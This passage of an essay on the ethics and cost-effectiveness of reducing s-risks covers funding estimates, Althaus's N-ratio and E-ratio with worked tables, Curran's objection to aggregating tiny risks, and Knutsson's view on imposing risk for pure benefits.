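On the borrowed figures, 100,000 donors like Shivani would together lower a 1% total risk by 1 in 10,000, as much as the measure that made every scenario 1% less likely. S-risk work has far less funding than that. The two main organisations were hoping to raise about $600,000 between them, which would lower the total by about 1 in 17 million. The first $600,000 may achieve more than this, because a neglected field should still have its best opportunities left.

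### Rival causes

A small reduction in a huge risk may still be the best use of money, depending on the alternatives. DiGiovanni gives several reasons why s-risks may be comparatively easy to reduce. Few people are working on them. Preventing the worst futures may require fewer things to go right than creating a wonderful one. With AI, it may be enough to control certain kinds of behaviour without completely solving alignment.

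But he thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, and the two considerations could balance. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and s-risks a 1% chance, but a donation reduces s-risks by a proportion ten times as large as it would reduce extinction risk. The donation would then lower either probability by the same amount, and the donor would have to decide which outcome is worse.

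Another candidate for priority is the suffering that already exists. DiGiovanni argues that averting the worst futures would prevent far more suffering than improving typical ones. If a typical future contains 10 units of suffering and the worst contains 10,000, a 1% chance of the worst contributes 100 units to the expected total, about ten times as much as the typical future. He also thinks later generations may well end many of today's causes of suffering without our help, because health has improved and cultured meat could replace animal farming. But we have much better evidence about present suffering than about s-risks, and later generations can't help those who are suffering now.

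Some philosophers would prioritise preventing extinction for a different reason. If humanity survives, it has more time to work out what matters and act on the answer. DiGiovanni replies that an s-risk might also prevent this, because humans might have lost control to an AI or spread too far apart to coordinate.

*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose possible outcomes include s-risks, and reducing s-risks to making the tickets we already hold more valuable. People who disagree about whether to prevent extinction can therefore agree that reducing s-risks is good, though they may still disagree about how much to spend on it.

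### How much suffering counts against happiness

Suffering-focused views differ in how much extra weight they give to preventing suffering. On some, it takes a much larger amount of happiness to make up for a given amount of suffering. On others, no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. A related position, the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally, so they may prioritise preventing extinction if s-risks are improbable enough.

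David Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (2018) reduces much of this disagreement to two numbers. The normative ratio, or N-ratio, measures how much more important it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. Someone with an N-ratio of 100:1 thinks it is a hundred times as important. The expected ratio, or E-ratio, is the amount of good a person expects in the future compared with the amount of bad. If happiness and suffering are the only things that matter, then:

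value of the future = expected happiness − N × expected suffering

The future is worth having if the E-ratio is higher than the N-ratio, and the break-even point is where the two are equal. The larger the gap between them, the stronger the case for preventing extinction if the E-ratio is higher, or for reducing s-risks if the N-ratio is higher.

The total probability of s-risks affects the E-ratio. Imagine a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 5 units of ordinary suffering, in which an s-risk would add another 500 units of suffering:

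| Total probability of an s-risk | Expected suffering | E-ratio | Value of the future if N is 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5.0005 | About 200:1 | About 250 |
| 1% | 10 | 100:1 | −500 |
| 10% | 55 | About 18:1 | −7,250 |

Someone with an N-ratio of 150:1 would want humanity to survive if the chance of s-risks were 1 in a million, but would think the future worse than nothing if the chance were 1%. The aggregation argument matters a lot to this person, but less to someone with an N-ratio of 1:1, who would value the future at 945 even if the chance were 10%.

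People don't have to think the future is bad to put s-risks first. Take the 1% row, and suppose one grant makes survival more likely by 1 in a million, while another reduces expected suffering by a millionth of its size. If humanity will very probably survive anyway, the two grants are worth:

survival grant = (1,000 − 10 × N) ÷ 1,000,000

s-risk grant = (10 × N) ÷ 1,000,000

The two grants are equally valuable at an N-ratio of 50:1. A person with an N-ratio of 60:1 would value the future at 400 units and still prefer the s-risk grant. If the s-risk grant were ten times as effective, the break-even ratio would fall to about 9:1, and if it were a tenth as effective, the ratio would rise to about 91:1. How well each grant works can matter as much as the donor's moral views. Althaus likewise warns that donors need to consider tractability and neglectedness alongside the two ratios.

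He suggests estimating a person's N-ratio by asking questions like the following. Suppose you could create a utopia of extremely kind and intelligent people, but 100 others in that world would suffer extremely. How many happy people would it take for you to create it? Someone who answers a million requires 10,000 happy people for each one who suffers. Some people might say that no number is enough.

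The answers depend on the kinds of happiness and suffering involved. Althaus imagines a woman, Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression in return for one good hour, so no single ratio describes her preferences. He also doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, so a ratio means little unless we specify what someone is trading for what. He still thinks that choosing these numbers rather arbitrarily and reasoning from them is often better than making the whole decision arbitrarily.

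### Adding up claims across people

All these calculations add up benefits and harms to different people. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to decide whom to help, even if it correctly identifies the best outcome. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) gives the example of a bystander who can stop a train before it kills a man lying on the track, but doing so will make all the passengers late. Most people think she should stop it, however many passengers there are.

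Curran then describes a philanthropist called Arthur, who can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for research on AI security. The research would halve a 1 in a million risk of an AI disaster that would kill all 100 million people in a country. In expectation it saves:

100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives

That is 40 more than the treatment, but Curran argues that Arthur should treat the patients, because each of them has a claim to be saved from almost certain death, while each inhabitant of the country has a claim only to a 1 in 2 million reduction in risk.

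Curran supports this with the case of Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road. He would be wrong not to help, although crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him. She thinks that if his tiny risk can't compete with the child's large one, the tiny risks of many people shouldn't be added together to outweigh it either.

Her answer might be different if the 100 million risks were independent, because Arthur could then expect the research to save about 50 people. But an AI disaster would kill everyone or no one. There is a 99.99995% chance that the research saves nobody, so Arthur can't tell the ten patients that he let them die to save 50 others. Curran says that s-risks are all-or-nothing in the same way.

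Defenders of s-risk work can't answer Curran by showing that the total probability is high. She considers the objection that some long-term risks are much larger than the one in her example, and replies that possible victims' claims are weak because people can reduce such risks only slightly, however large they are. For example, if a donation lowers a 1% risk by 1 in a billion, each possible victim has a claim only to that reduction. She allows that there may be exceptions.

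The victims of an s-risk might suffer something far worse than death, which would strengthen their claims, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose we may add a claim to others only if it is at least 1% as strong as a dying patient's. At a probability of 1 in a billion, the harm would have to be ten million times as bad as death to meet that threshold.

Kosonen's asteroid is a problem for Curran. If each crew has only a tiny chance of saving everyone and could save ten patients instead, her reasoning seems to imply that every crew should help its patients, in which case the asteroid hits. She could avoid this by judging the crews' efforts together, but people could then judge donations to s-risk work together too. That would make the claims stronger, but each claim would still be weak if a programme lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000.

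Knutsson also rejects the idea that larger benefits to some people are enough to justify serious risks to others. He asks who creates a risk, who bears it and who benefits. If you drive a badly injured person to hospital a little too fast, you put pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but you may prevent a lifetime of chronic pain. The same driving would be much harder to justify if its only purpose were to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls such a gain in pleasure a pure benefit, because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

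Knutsson applies this to plans to fill space with happy people. The people who would suffer if such a plan went wrong can't consent to it. If it had gone well, they would not have been the happy people, because such different futures would contain different people. The plan would therefore expose some people to extreme suffering to give others a pure benefit. Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create happy lives should generally use only measures that do not make large-scale severe suffering more likely.

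His argument restricts what people may do to prevent extinction or create happy lives, but it does not show that they should fund s-risk research before helping the sick. Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that something else is more urgent, such as the suffering of people alive now. He does not think this rules out a strong focus on s-risks, but he wants significant resources to go to present suffering as well. He suggests, among other things, helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. This might discourage later wars and so reduce a major risk factor for s-risks, and the victims would benefit even if it did not.
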